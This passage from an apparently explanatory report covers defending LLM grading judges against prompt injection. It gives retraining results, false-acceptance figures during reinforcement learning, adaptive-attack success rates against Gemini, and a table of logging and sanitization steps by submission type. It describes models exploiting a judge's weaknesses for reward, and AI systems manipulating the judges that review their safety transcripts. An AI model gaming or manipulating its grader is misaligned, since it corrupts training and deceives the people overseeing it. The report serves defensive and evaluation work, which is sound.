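The variety of training strings mattered more than their number. Training on the 265 strings as found did not improve Omni-Judge, because a few kinds dominated. The 4.0% is probably optimistic, since Li, Wu and Liu trained one judge per set size and compared the sizes on the same test strings. On 3,954 strings from a later search, the judge trained equally on all nine kinds had a false acceptance rate of 12.3%.

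The judge accepted 100% of the correct answers in the test, but those answers had the same untidy format as the acceptable answers in training. The result doesn't show whether the judge still accepts a correct answer written as "one half" or a proof by an unusual method.

Li, Wu and Liu also used a retrained Qwen3-30B to supply rewards while a small model learned to solve mathematics problems. They ran the training ten times with each version of the judge:

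| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average false acceptances per run, out of 8,000 outputs | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 false acceptances | 5 | 0 |
| Share of rewarded answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Share of all answers that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The retrained judge still made mistakes, and in two of its ten runs the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average. This experiment used strings sampled as found, which worked as well as the balanced set on Qwen3-30B. It therefore shows that retraining can protect the rewards, but not that variety is the reason. A similar experiment with Omni-Judge was uninformative because the small model never found that judge's weakness, even without retraining.

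Attackers who adapt remain a problem. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks without noticeable loss of general ability, and attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 then worked 18% of the time instead of 92%. But one attack method adapted to the new model succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. Adding a warning to the prompt cut this to 6.2%. *SecPO* (2026) reports a newer training method that reduced the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 89.6% to 10.5%, with similar performance on ordinary tasks. Neither study tested models acting as judges.

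A school that rents its judge from a provider usually can't retrain it this way. It can instead choose a judge that resists attacks, and it should repeat its own tests on honest work whenever the provider updates the model.

### What to record and when to show it

The recommendations from here on are judgments, since none of these studies compared ways of logging changes or handling complaints. A service that alters submissions should save the original before any program changes it, the text the judge received, and the difference between them. It should also record every verdict and the versions of the sanitizer and the judge. The difference should name each changed character, because some changes, such as a replaced look-alike letter, aren't visible on a screen.

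For short answers, the best time to show students the change is before they submit. A message such as "We read your answer as 102" lets a student who typed 10² correct it immediately, and gives a cheating student little useful information. For longer work, the service could show the change alongside the mark and let the student ask a teacher to grade the original. If students can resubmit, the service should wait until the deadline has passed to show the change, because students could otherwise use it to find a payload that gets through sanitization.

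The last row of the table concerns safety transcripts, which are records of what an AI system did during a test. A judge reads them to find harmful or deceptive behavior, so an attempt to manipulate the judge may be what the test is meant to find.

| Submission | Lightest defensible step | Basis for the step | What to log | When the author sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics answer | Use an answer box; apply rules first, then let a judge read rejected answers unaltered | Evidence that this recovers correct answers; judgment that the box limits attacks enough | Raw answer, parsed answer, changed characters | Before submitting |
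| Code | Run tests on the unaltered file in isolation; use a judge only for readability, with a warning | Judgment | File, test results, any text removed for the judge and the difference | With the mark, if anything changed or a flag affected it |
| Essay | Give the judge the original with a warning after it; run a detector that only logs | Mixed evidence for warnings; judgment for the rest | Original, flags, any sanitized copy and the difference | With the mark, and before it is final if a flag affected it |
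| Research paper | Give the judge the original file; send hidden text and instructions to reviewers to an editor | Judgment | File, extracted text, difference between them | Before the decision, with a chance to reply |
| Safety transcript | Delete nothing; mark the transcript as data and send disagreements between judges to a person | Weak evidence for marking; judgment for the rest | Full transcript, the marked copy and the difference, every verdict and refusal | The system's developers see it after the verdict |
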